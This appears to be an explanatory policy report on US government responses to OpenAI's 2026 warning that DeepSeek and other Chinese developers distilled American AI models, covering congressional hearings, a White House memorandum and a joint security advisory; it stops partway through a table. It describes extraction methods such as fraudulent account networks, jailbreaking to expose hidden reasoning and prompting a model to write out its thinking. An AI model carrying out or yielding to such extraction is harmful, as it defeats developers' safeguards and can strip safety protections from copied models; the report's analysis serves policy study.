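# Policy responses in Washington to OpenAI's DeepSeek distillation warning

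## What distillation is and what OpenAI told Congress

Distillation is a method of training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a letter that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was distilling American models without permission and hiding it. OpenAI had made a similar complaint a year earlier. In the months after the letter, the White House, the Commerce Department and several committees of Congress considered or adopted measures against distillation without permission and the companies they blamed for it, though OpenAI did not prompt all of these measures.

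### How distillation works

A developer sends a large number of questions or instructions, called prompts, to an existing model, the "teacher". The developer stores each answer with its prompt, usually discards the poor answers, and trains its own model, the "student", on the remaining pairs. For each pair, the training software adjusts the student's parameters (the billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine how a model behaves) to make the teacher's answer to that prompt slightly more likely. After enough pairs, the student starts to answer new prompts in a style similar to the teacher's and with some of its skill.

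Google researchers developed the original version of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. The student model learned from all the probabilities the teacher model assigned to possible answers, such as "wolf" and "dog". Outside customers of a commercial language model generally see only the text of its answers, not these probabilities. Distilling a language model today is therefore mostly a way to generate training data, as Toner (2026) explained to senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

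The teacher can also score several answers written by the student, which is then trained to favour the high-scoring ones. A Reuters report, published by The News as *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, described only this method. Most other accounts mention only the copying of answers, but OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of both.

In either case the traffic passes through the application programming interface, or API, which paying customers' software also uses to send requests to a model and receive its outputs. A company that wants to distil a rival's model needs accounts and requests that look like ordinary business, but it does not need to break into anything.

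The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target particular skills in the student model by choosing which prompts to send and how many (CNAS 2026). For example, a company that wants its model to program better asks for programs. Good training data is expensive to find or commission, and distillation produces it automatically. Toner says distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of building a model.

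Distillation gives the distiller a sample of the teacher model's behaviour, not the model itself. The teacher's weights stay on its owner's servers, in a file that Toner puts at several terabytes for a leading model. A thief who copied that file would immediately have all of the model's capabilities without paying to train it. The distiller's sample does not include the teacher's architecture or training recipe, and the distiller still needs a capable model to start from, as well as engineers and a great many chips. How much a given campaign improves a student is hard to measure from outside, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, and the improvement probably varies with the skill in question and the lab's competence. How much of China's AI progress comes from distillation is disputed.

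### Permitted and adversarial distillation

OpenAI sells tools for distillation and does not object to the practice in itself. Companies routinely distil their own models because small models are cheaper and faster to run. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones, and the image-generation company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium model into smaller versions that anyone can download. Enterprise customers can do something similar under licence, using OpenAI's tools to fine-tune (train further) a small OpenAI model on the answers of a large one. Academics also distil commercial models for research, which Toner says the field largely accepts so long as the researchers are not building a commercial rival.

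OpenAI uses that last condition to separate acceptable distillation from unacceptable distillation. ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI's content* repeats remarks by a person close to OpenAI, who said after the first accusations against DeepSeek that the trouble starts when customers take the outputs off OpenAI's platform "to create your own model for your own purposes".

The line between permitted and forbidden distillation is contractual. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to develop "models that compete with OpenAI" or to get round its rate limits and protective measures. The newsletter post *Distilling the arguments down* sets out both clauses and asks why the model companies have not relied on copyright instead. One answer is that they probably could not. Under current American doctrine, the raw output of a language model generally attracts no copyright,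 so OpenAI probably holds no copyright in the text that a distiller collects. Trade secret law may offer more protection. Toner allows that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation "could potentially be considered" acquisition of a trade secret by improper means.

Adversarial distillation means distilling a company's model in violation of its terms, typically through disguised accounts. The companies tend to call it a "distillation attack", and a bill in the House calls it a "model extraction attack". The word "attack" fits the disguise better than the queries, which are often unremarkable individually. This complicates most of the proposed remedies. Toner warned the senators that many ways to clamp down on adversarial distillation would probably flag legitimate customers too.

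Interconnects' *The distillation panic* treats distillation through commercial APIs as a long-standing grey area and gives examples from American laboratories. Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models in large part from Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The research institute Ai2 built its Olmo models with help from both open and closed models. During the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, it emerged that Musk's company xAI had been distilling from OpenAI. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, names xAI among the American companies that have accused Chinese developers of the same practice.

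### DeepSeek and the complaints of 2025

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou with close ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, controls both. DeepSeek started in 2023 and released a language model called V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Very few developers had such a model at the time, and the best known was OpenAI's o1. Technology shares fell after DeepSeek let anyone download the result and said that training had cost $5.6 million, far less than its American competitors were spending.

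Within days, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began to investigate whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken outputs without authorisation. David Sacks, whom President Trump had just appointed to oversee AI and cryptocurrency policy, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but gave no details. When Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, asked OpenAI for details, the company declined to provide them. It said more generally that Chinese companies and others were "constantly trying to distill" leading American models, and that it had worked with Microsoft to identify such attempts and close the accounts involved.

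Nolan also pointed out a problem that has persisted since the accusation: OpenAI can examine its own records, but it would need DeepSeek's internal data to prove what DeepSeek did with the outputs. It was also uncertain how R1 could have been distilled from o1, because OpenAI hid o1's full chain of reasoning from users. A distiller would have had to work from the visible answers, though Nolan thought these might be enough, since o1 set them out in steps.

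In the spring, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee) took up the question. The bipartisan panel, chaired by Republican John Moolenaar, investigates and makes recommendations, while other committees handle bills. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the Select Committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create its model. OpenAI had supplied part of the evidence. CyberScoop reported that an unnamed OpenAI executive wrote to the committee that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees getting around the guardrails on OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning. Other people in the industry told the committee that DeepSeek staff had bought "dozens" of accounts under aliases. OpenAI also claimed that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data,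 according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025).

This evidence is less independent than it looks. The committee relied on OpenAI's testimony, and Sacks, as Nolan reported the interview, was talking about evidence that OpenAI held. Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told the Select Committee in April 2026 that independent reporting had corroborated its finding. One of the two articles in the supporting footnote is Nolan's, which consists of Sacks's remark, OpenAI's refusal to elaborate and an explanation of why proof would be hard to find. Mahmood's other evidence is that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. That does suggest its training data included ChatGPT's outputs, but the open web was full of ChatGPT transcripts by 2024, and a developer collecting web pages could have picked them up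 without querying OpenAI's models.

"Unlawful" is a strong word as well. The breach that Toner describes is a breach of contract.

DeepSeek's researchers eventually responded in September 2025, when they published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*. In the accompanying documents, they denied that the model's success had depended on training with rivals' outputs, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. Outsiders cannot verify either the accusation or the denial. The denial also covers only R1, and OpenAI's next complaint was about what came after it.

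### The February memo

OpenAI addressed its letter of 12 February 2026 (the February memo) to the same committee. Mahmood gives the title as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". It recalls OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, which contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI sent the letter when it did because it expected DeepSeek to release a more powerful model around the Lunar New Year, and wanted the committee to have "an updated assessment of its evolving distillation tactics" beforehand. Telecom Live's *Sam Altman's OpenAI accuses Chinese DeepSeek of copying AI models* reproduces this passage.

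The memo centres on account activity, which Bloomberg's reporters, who saw the text, summarised in an article that ran as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. According to the memo, an internal review had tied certain accounts to DeepSeek employees, and the accounts' users had sent requests through intermediaries that masked the source. DeepSeek employees had also written software to collect outputs from American models automatically. OpenAI had found networks of unauthorised resellers, which are one kind of fraudulent account network, a set of accounts that someone creates or resells to give users access the model's owner forbids. OpenAI also reported suspicious activity by "several major Chinese LLM providers" (LLM stands for large language model) and some university laboratories, and occasionally from Russia.

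OpenAI described the operations as "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", meaning that the operators collected its models' answers and also used the models to filter data and to replace the human reviewers whose feedback developers use in training. OpenAI had already told the committee about grading and filtering in 2025, though Mahmood presents these uses as an escalation. The memo's main new claim seems to be that the operators used "new, obfuscated methods" to evade defences the company had added since then.

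OpenAI inferred that the accounts were part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work in order to train the successor to R1. The inference is reasonable, since people who work for a model developer, hide where they are and collect a competitor's answers by machine are quite likely to be gathering training data. But some of the evidence also fits other explanations. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so anyone there who wants to use them, even just to compare a rival's product with their own, has to disguise the origin of the request. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that some of the usage would be "highly beneficial" for creating competing models, which describes only how the outputs could be useful. Account records cannot show whether DeepSeek trained on them, in which model, or with what improvement. Bloomberg's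 article gives no count of accounts or exchanges, though Anthropic, another American developer, published such figures about its own service later that month.

OpenAI's safety argument is that distillation tends to lose a model's safeguards. A student model trained on a teacher's useful answers learns to be useful, but it learns the teacher's refusals only if the distiller collects and keeps them. OpenAI warned that the result could be a capable model that gives "dangerous outputs in high-risk domains", with biology and chemistry as the main worry. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, summarised this part of the memo as pointing to potential efforts to override ChatGPT's own protections on chemical and biological weapons. That would be a different and more serious charge,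 and the words that journalists quoted from the memo do not support it. OpenAI also complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censors answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square. That may well be true, but it has little to do with distillation, since no one suggests that DeepSeek copied the censorship from ChatGPT.

The memo also addressed competition between countries. OpenAI wrote that "infrastructure is destiny", and that chips, electricity and data centres will decide which countries can train and deploy frontier systems, the most capable models of their time. This is somewhat at odds with its main complaint, since a rival that can acquire much of a model's ability through an API needs less infrastructure. The two points are compatible if, as FDD reads it, Chinese developers distil because American export controls keep the best chips from them.

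The request to the government that Mahmood quotes is modest. OpenAI wanted officials to work with industry "to establish norms and best practices on distillation defenses". It said that distillation has legitimate uses and that it objected to "imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities". Much of what Washington later considered is far more forceful.

Chairman Moolenaar treated OpenAI's allegation as established fact. "This is part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill," he said the same day, adding that DeepSeek had "ripped off OpenAI." DeepSeek, High-Flyer and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to reporters. OpenAI declined to comment on its memo.

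OpenAI has a clear commercial interest in the issue. It has invested billions of dollars and charges for its best services, while DeepSeek's chatbot has no monthly subscription. Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026) notes that unauthorised distillation could give DeepSeek the benefit of OpenAI's expensive training without the investment. Restrictions on Chinese competitors would help OpenAI whether or not distillation accounts for their progress. OpenAI has also faced lawsuits accusing it of appropriating other people's work to train its own models. None of this makes the account records false, and it would be odd for a company to stay silent about customers who were breaking its terms. But OpenAI holds the records and stands to profit from the conclusion, which is a reason to want someone else to examine them. OpenAI has since accused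 a second Chinese developer, Moonshot, of wide-scale distillation, in September 2026, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

### Who can act in Washington

OpenAI can close accounts and, in principle, sue for breach of contract, though it would have trouble collecting damages from a company in Hangzhou. Anything stronger needs the government, where several bodies share the powers:

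- **Congress** writes statutes, funds agencies and investigates. Its main bill on the subject is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283).
- **The White House** directs the agencies. Its science office issued a memorandum on adversarial distillation in April 2026 (NSTM-4), in which, as The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reported, it promised to share intelligence with American AI companies.
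- **The Commerce Department** contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to which exports of specified items need a licence. Commerce's standards institute, NIST, evaluates models.
- **The Treasury** enforces sanctions, including those that the President orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows the blocking of property and transactions. A 2022 law on stolen trade secrets, which IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* proposes to use against DeepSeek, requires the President to penalise foreign persons who knowingly benefit from significant thefts.
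- **The State Department** takes American complaints to other governments and has a vote on additions to the Entity List.
- **The security agencies** collect and circulate information about threats. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee, drew on an advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had issued together that September.

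## How the warning reached the White House

The White House responded to the complaints about distillation on 23 April 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's letter, when its science office sent federal agencies a memorandum (NSTM-4). Google and Anthropic had published their own findings in February, and the officials and witnesses who took up the subject in April drew on all three companies' accounts. Anthropic's findings seem to have shaped the government's response more than OpenAI's, probably because Anthropic named more companies and gave numbers.

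### Google and Anthropic

Google published its complaint on the same day as OpenAI's, in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report from Google Threat Intelligence Group that deals mostly with hackers. The report describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against the Gemini model. Gemini reasons through a problem before it answers, and Google usually shows users only a summary of that reasoning. Whoever ran the campaign told Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the main language of the user's question. Google took this as an attempt to extract the full reasoning and reproduce it in languages other than English. It said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

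Google found extraction attempts by "private sector entities all over the world" and by researchers, but did not name a company or single out China. It found no direct attacks on frontier models from the sophisticated hacking groups it tracks. It called distillation a form of intellectual property theft, although it accused these users of breaking its own terms of service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much more detail eleven days later, on 23 February. Anthropic makes the Claude models and does not sell access to them in China. The company accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

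MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these exchanges. It wanted Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

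Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, generated more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of accounts of different types. The abilities it targeted included coding, data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. Anthropic matched data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

DeepSeek's total was far smaller, at more than 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gives a distiller training material for a reasoning model even if the teacher's real reasoning is hidden. It also had Claude grade answers, a use that OpenAI had reported too. In other prompts, it asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these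 to train its own models to avoid censored topics, so distillation may have contributed a little to the censorship that OpenAI complained about. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

DeepSeek, the main subject of OpenAI's letter, therefore accounted for less than one per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. This small share affects any estimate of the campaigns' value. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate by Ai2 researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that Anthropic's total, even divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude".

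But the companies collected different amounts of text. At Lambert's rate, MiniMax collected roughly 20 to 50 times as much as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, while DeepSeek collected between a fifth and three fifths as much as it used for R1. Anthropic could count only what it detected, and a few billion tokens of well-chosen reasoning might be quite valuable. Still, DeepSeek's known traffic with Claude seems unlikely to be the main source of a new model.

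Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. It based them on internet addresses, request data and the infrastructure behind the accounts, and in some cases on what other companies saw on their own platforms. It did not publish the underlying records. The evidence against MiniMax looks strongest, because Anthropic saw the traffic change in response to a product launch before MiniMax released a model.

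The number of accounts is harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers who run what it calls "hydra clusters", networks of fraudulent accounts in which a new account replaces each one that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so some of the 24,000 accounts may also have served ordinary users. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would not be unusual for a business customer. Anthropic says it recognises distillation by looking across accounts for thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at the same narrow skill.

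Anthropic also used the post to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It wrote that Chinese developers' rapid progress had wrongly persuaded people that the controls were failing, when this progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A count of exchanges cannot establish that the progress depended on those capabilities to that extent. Anthropic added that distilling on this scale requires advanced chips, which is reasonable, since a student model still has to be trained.

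### The April hearings

The House Select Committee on China held a hearing on 16 April called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The prepared text of the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* (2026) begins with chip smuggling and a $2.5 billion criminal case from the previous month.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked three witnesses whether distillation was the most significant way for China to acquire advanced models illicitly. Their answers appear in the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, called it "a major issue" but thought access to computing power was "up there" too. Mahmood was worried about model weights, which he said American companies could not protect if the Chinese Communist Party decided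 to steal them. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator think tank, said leading AI researchers had consistently told him that distillation and access to American chips explained China's rapid progress.

Mahmood and Chan disagreed in their written testimony about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. Mahmood pointed out that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a fairly steady seven months. He argued that copying would naturally produce such a consistent gap and that independent innovation would be very unlikely to. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a competitor that reads the same research and works with fewer chips could also stay a steady distance behind.

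Chan (2026) attributed China's position to several things, including more efficient models, smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and distillation. He said distillation can improve a model only so much. As evidence of real innovation, he cited a method DeepSeek developed to reduce the computing and memory a model needs, which other Chinese developers have since adopted. His account fits the public evidence better, though neither witness could say how much distillation had contributed to any particular model.

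The committee published a report on the day of the hearing, and *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) summarises it. Seven of the eight findings are about chips, the machines that make them, cloud computing or weak enforcement. The summary recommends four bills by name, all of which deal with hardware or cloud access to it.

The remaining finding is that China extracts capabilities from American developers "through industrial-scale fraud". As evidence, the House Select Committee on China cited its own 2025 investigation of DeepSeek, OpenAI's February memo, Anthropic's post and Google's report. It quoted OpenAI's statement in the memo that most of the adversarial distillation on its platform "appears to originate from China".

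The committee had also researched the resellers itself. It found that one, CloseAI, advertised "model distillation training" as a core use of its service and sought customers whom American platforms had repeatedly banned. Programmers had made about 11,000 modified copies of two free tools for rerouting API requests. This evidence is useful because it is independent of the American developers' account records. It shows that distillers can easily buy access, but not what DeepSeek or anyone else did with it.

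The committee wanted the government to treat adversarial distillation as industrial espionage. It recommended that the State Department refer suitable cases to prosecutors under the Economic Espionage Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It also wanted BIS to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. But the committee conceded that it was using "steal" in a "broader strategic sense", and that some of the conduct it described exploits "newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly".

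Toner addressed the legal question six days later, on 22 April, at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. Toner told the senators there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. The American companies had concluded that this breached their terms of service, "i.e. a contractual violation". In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI argued that "theft" was effective rhetoric but an inaccurate description of distillation.

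Prosecutors do not enforce terms of service, so to punish a distiller the government must either show that the conduct also broke a criminal law or use powers that do not require a crime, such as export controls and sanctions. This may be why so many of the proposals in Washington rely on those powers.

Toner also advised against measures aimed only at distillation, because they could make American products harder to sell or take staff away from detecting Chinese use of the models in cyberattacks. She wanted the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies were coordinating their campaigns and whether their government was helping. The public evidence had not settled either question.

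### The text of NSTM-4

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4) on 23 April and addressed it to the heads of executive departments and agencies. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the bill against model extraction.

Kratsios wrote that the government had information that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill US frontier AI systems". He said the operators were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection, and jailbreaking (writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) to expose proprietary information. Defense One (2026) noted that he did not name the companies responsible. The passages that journalists and lawyers have quoted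 also omit the source of the information, the number of campaigns and the American models targeted. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government had its own intelligence or was repeating the developers' reports.

Kratsios conceded in the memorandum, quoted by Asia Times, that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He complained that they let foreign companies release products that perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a lower cost, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). This claim is narrower than the talk of stolen models in Congress, and it is compatible with Toner's view that distillation is one of several aids to Chinese developers.

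Kratsios added that distillers can strip out a model's security protocols and the mechanisms that keep its answers ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking". OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned about lost safeguards. The concern about neutrality reflects the administration's own priorities, since President Trump had signed an executive order in July 2025 requiring the AI models that federal agencies buy to be neutral and truth-seeking.

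In the memorandum, Kratsios criticised "surreptitious, unauthorized" campaigns and promised to share information about "unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation". These terms exclude lawful distillation, such as a developer shrinking its own model or a customer using OpenAI's distillation tools under licence. They also seem to exclude an academic who distils a commercial model on a small scale, even if the model's terms forbid it. But Kratsios did not say how many queries make a campaign industrial, so the wording offers little help to a company deciding which customers to investigate.

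He made four commitments on behalf of the administration. The government will tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, including the tactics and actors involved. It will help the companies coordinate their defences and work with them on best practices to "identify, mitigate, and remediate" distillation. It will also "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable".

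None of these commitments places a duty on a company or gives an agency a new power. Kratsios's office advises the President and cannot regulate companies or impose sanctions. The memorandum took effect immediately but contained very little that anyone could enforce. In June, President Trump followed it with his own memorandum, which directed senior officials, including the Defense Secretary and the head of the National Security Agency, to work with companies on protocols to prevent the theft or copying of advanced models (Government Executive, 2026).

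The commitment on accountability drew the most disagreement. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* calls its wording "deliberately open-ended" and accepts that it imposes no penalties yet, but argues that this is an advantage because the President could not withhold automatic sanctions in exchange for a change in behaviour. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, compared the commitments with the ineffective measures the United States had used during twenty years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He thought the new commitments were reasonable and would make some difference, but would not stop the campaigns.

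Uren's main objection was that Kratsios had not mentioned stronger limits on chip exports, which Uren considers the government's most effective tool. He suspected a diplomatic reason, because Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May and a dispute over chips could have upset the visit. Chan told the Associated Press that the same visit might make Trump reluctant to press China over the House bill. The President's discretion gives him leverage only if the Chinese companies believe he might use it, and the timing of the visit gave them some reason to doubt that.

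Moolenaar welcomed the memorandum the same day. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026), he said it "complements the work my colleagues and I are doing in Congress". He mentioned his committee's April report but not OpenAI's letter.

### The message to other governments

The next day, 24 April, the State Department reportedly instructed American diplomats by cable to warn foreign governments about alleged extraction by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security. Reuters had reported on the cable, in which the department told diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of US AI models". The department had also sent Beijing a demarche, a formal diplomatic statement of its concerns.

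The instruction was more specific than NSTM-4 because it named companies. It was one of the few steps that could affect resellers outside China, whom American agencies cannot easily reach without help from their host governments. The reports do not describe what the diplomats were to ask those governments to do.

China rejected the accusations. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an embassy spokesman who objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies" and said China valued intellectual property rights. The Foreign Ministry in Beijing called the American claims groundless. As O'Brien reports them, neither statement addressed the accounts Anthropic had described.

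### How much the February memo mattered

The order of events makes it tempting to say that OpenAI complained and the White House acted. The documents support a weaker claim. They differ in what they rely on:

| Document | Evidence it relies on |
|---|---|
| Select Committee report, 16 April | The February memo, Anthropic, Google, the committee's 2025 report and its own research on resellers |
| Mahmood's testimony, 16 April | The February memo first, then Anthropic and others |
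| Chan's testimony, 16 April | Anthropic first, then OpenAI and Google |
| Toner's testimony, 22 April | All three developers, with Anthropic's account described as the most detailed |
| NSTM-4, 23 April | Information held by the government, with no Chinese company named |
| Moolenaar's statement, 23 April | The committee's April report |
| State Department instruction, 24 April | Not reported, but it named the same three companies as Anthropic |

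The February memo was most influential in the Select Committee, to which OpenAI had addressed it. It also has one similarity to NSTM-4, in which Kratsios promised the kind of joint work on best practices that OpenAI had requested. The resemblance may mean little, because agencies offer to develop best practices with industry on many subjects. Anthropic had similarly called for a coordinated response by AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers, which is close to another of Kratsios's commitments.

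Other details point to Anthropic. Kratsios used the phrase "industrial-scale campaigns", as Anthropic had earlier. His "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" fits Anthropic's figure of about 24,000, while press accounts of OpenAI's letter give no total. The best clue is the State Department's list of three companies, all of which Anthropic had named in February. OpenAI had named only DeepSeek, referring to other Chinese developers as a group, and did not publicly accuse Moonshot until September. However, the State Department could have taken the names from the Select Committee, which repeated them on 16 April, or from unpublished intelligence.

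The government would likely have taken much the same steps without OpenAI's memo. Sacks and the Select Committee had both accused DeepSeek in 2025, though neither accusation led to a comparable White House memorandum that year. Google's report was already finished when OpenAI sent the memo, and Anthropic's evidence came from its own accounts. By March, Just Security was treating the three disclosures as a single pattern of "industrial-scale extraction attacks", which would have been visible with only two of them.

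Copying American models had also become more dangerous. In April, during the week before the Select Committee's hearing, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. André Carson, a Democratic member of the committee, asked the witnesses whether China would be as careful with a model that powerful. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who sponsored H.R. 8283, cited the "transformative cyber capabilities" of American models in defending his bill. This concern arose from Mythos, so OpenAI's February letter could not have prompted it.

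OpenAI may have played a larger role than the public record shows. The company may have briefed officials privately, and some of the information Kratsios mentioned may have come from its account records. The memo also gave the Select Committee recent evidence about DeepSeek, whose traffic with Claude was small. Without the memo, the committee would have had a weaker case against DeepSeek, though still a strong one against MiniMax and Moonshot.

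## The federal accusations against named Chinese companies

In his April memorandum, Kratsios accused only unnamed "foreign entities". In July he accused Moonshot by name, and in September three security agencies accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and four other Chinese companies. Officials gave more detail each time but published little evidence that outsiders could check.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and called it the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. The company acknowledged that K3 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. But K3 performed nearly as well and was cheap to use, which revived the argument in Washington over how Chinese developers were keeping up.

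On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was threatening sanctions, said the government was finding "watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese ones (quoted in Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). In the technical sense, a watermark is a pattern that a developer hides in its model's outputs, such as a slight preference for certain words, and can later detect statistically. A model trained on watermarked text can pick up the pattern. Detecting it in a Chinese model would be better evidence than account records, because it would come from the model itself. Bessent may have meant something looser, such as Chinese models that call themselves Claude. He did not name the models or describe a test in the quoted remark.

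The next day, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which let it "quickly switch between multiple methods of access to avoid detection". He also said Moonshot had trained its models on servers with GB300 chips, either newly acquired or used through Thailand. Kratsios expressed no doubt about these claims, but he did not say how many exchanges or accounts were involved, and Johnson noted that he did not explain how the government knew. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

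The claim about chips weakens the claim about Fable a little. GB300s are among Nvidia's best chips, and American export controls are supposed to stop Chinese companies from getting them. If Moonshot had them, the chips could explain some of K3's quality.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a sarcastic reply on X from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who said that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Xian's starting date looks too late, since Anthropic had announced Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, but that still leaves only five weeks before K3's launch. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, generally takes months for a model of this size. Moonshot must therefore have started K3 before it could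 use Fable, and can't have built it mainly from Fable, though it could have improved K3 by adding Fable's answers during the last weeks of fine-tuning.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Ai2 researcher Nathan Lambert concluded from the timeline that Fable "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" for K3, though it could help later models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers distillation by seven Chinese companies, including Moonshot. Only Zhipu's case involved Fable, and Zhipu gave up on the model after Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled its results. The report describes Moonshot as sending requests mostly to Opus, a less capable Claude model. Kratsios may still be right, because the report presents selected cases and Moonshot might have reached Fable through a cloud provider or bought transcripts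 from a reseller. But Anthropic was the company best placed to confirm the accusation, and it did not do so in that report.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A (2026) on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic had named three of them in February. The other three are Alibaba, the internet company that makes the Qwen models; StepFun, a developer in Shanghai; and Z.AI, the name Zhipu uses outside China.

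| Company | Period | American models on the agencies' list | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | Training V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Pro | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Improving Qwen at programming, customer service and other tasks |
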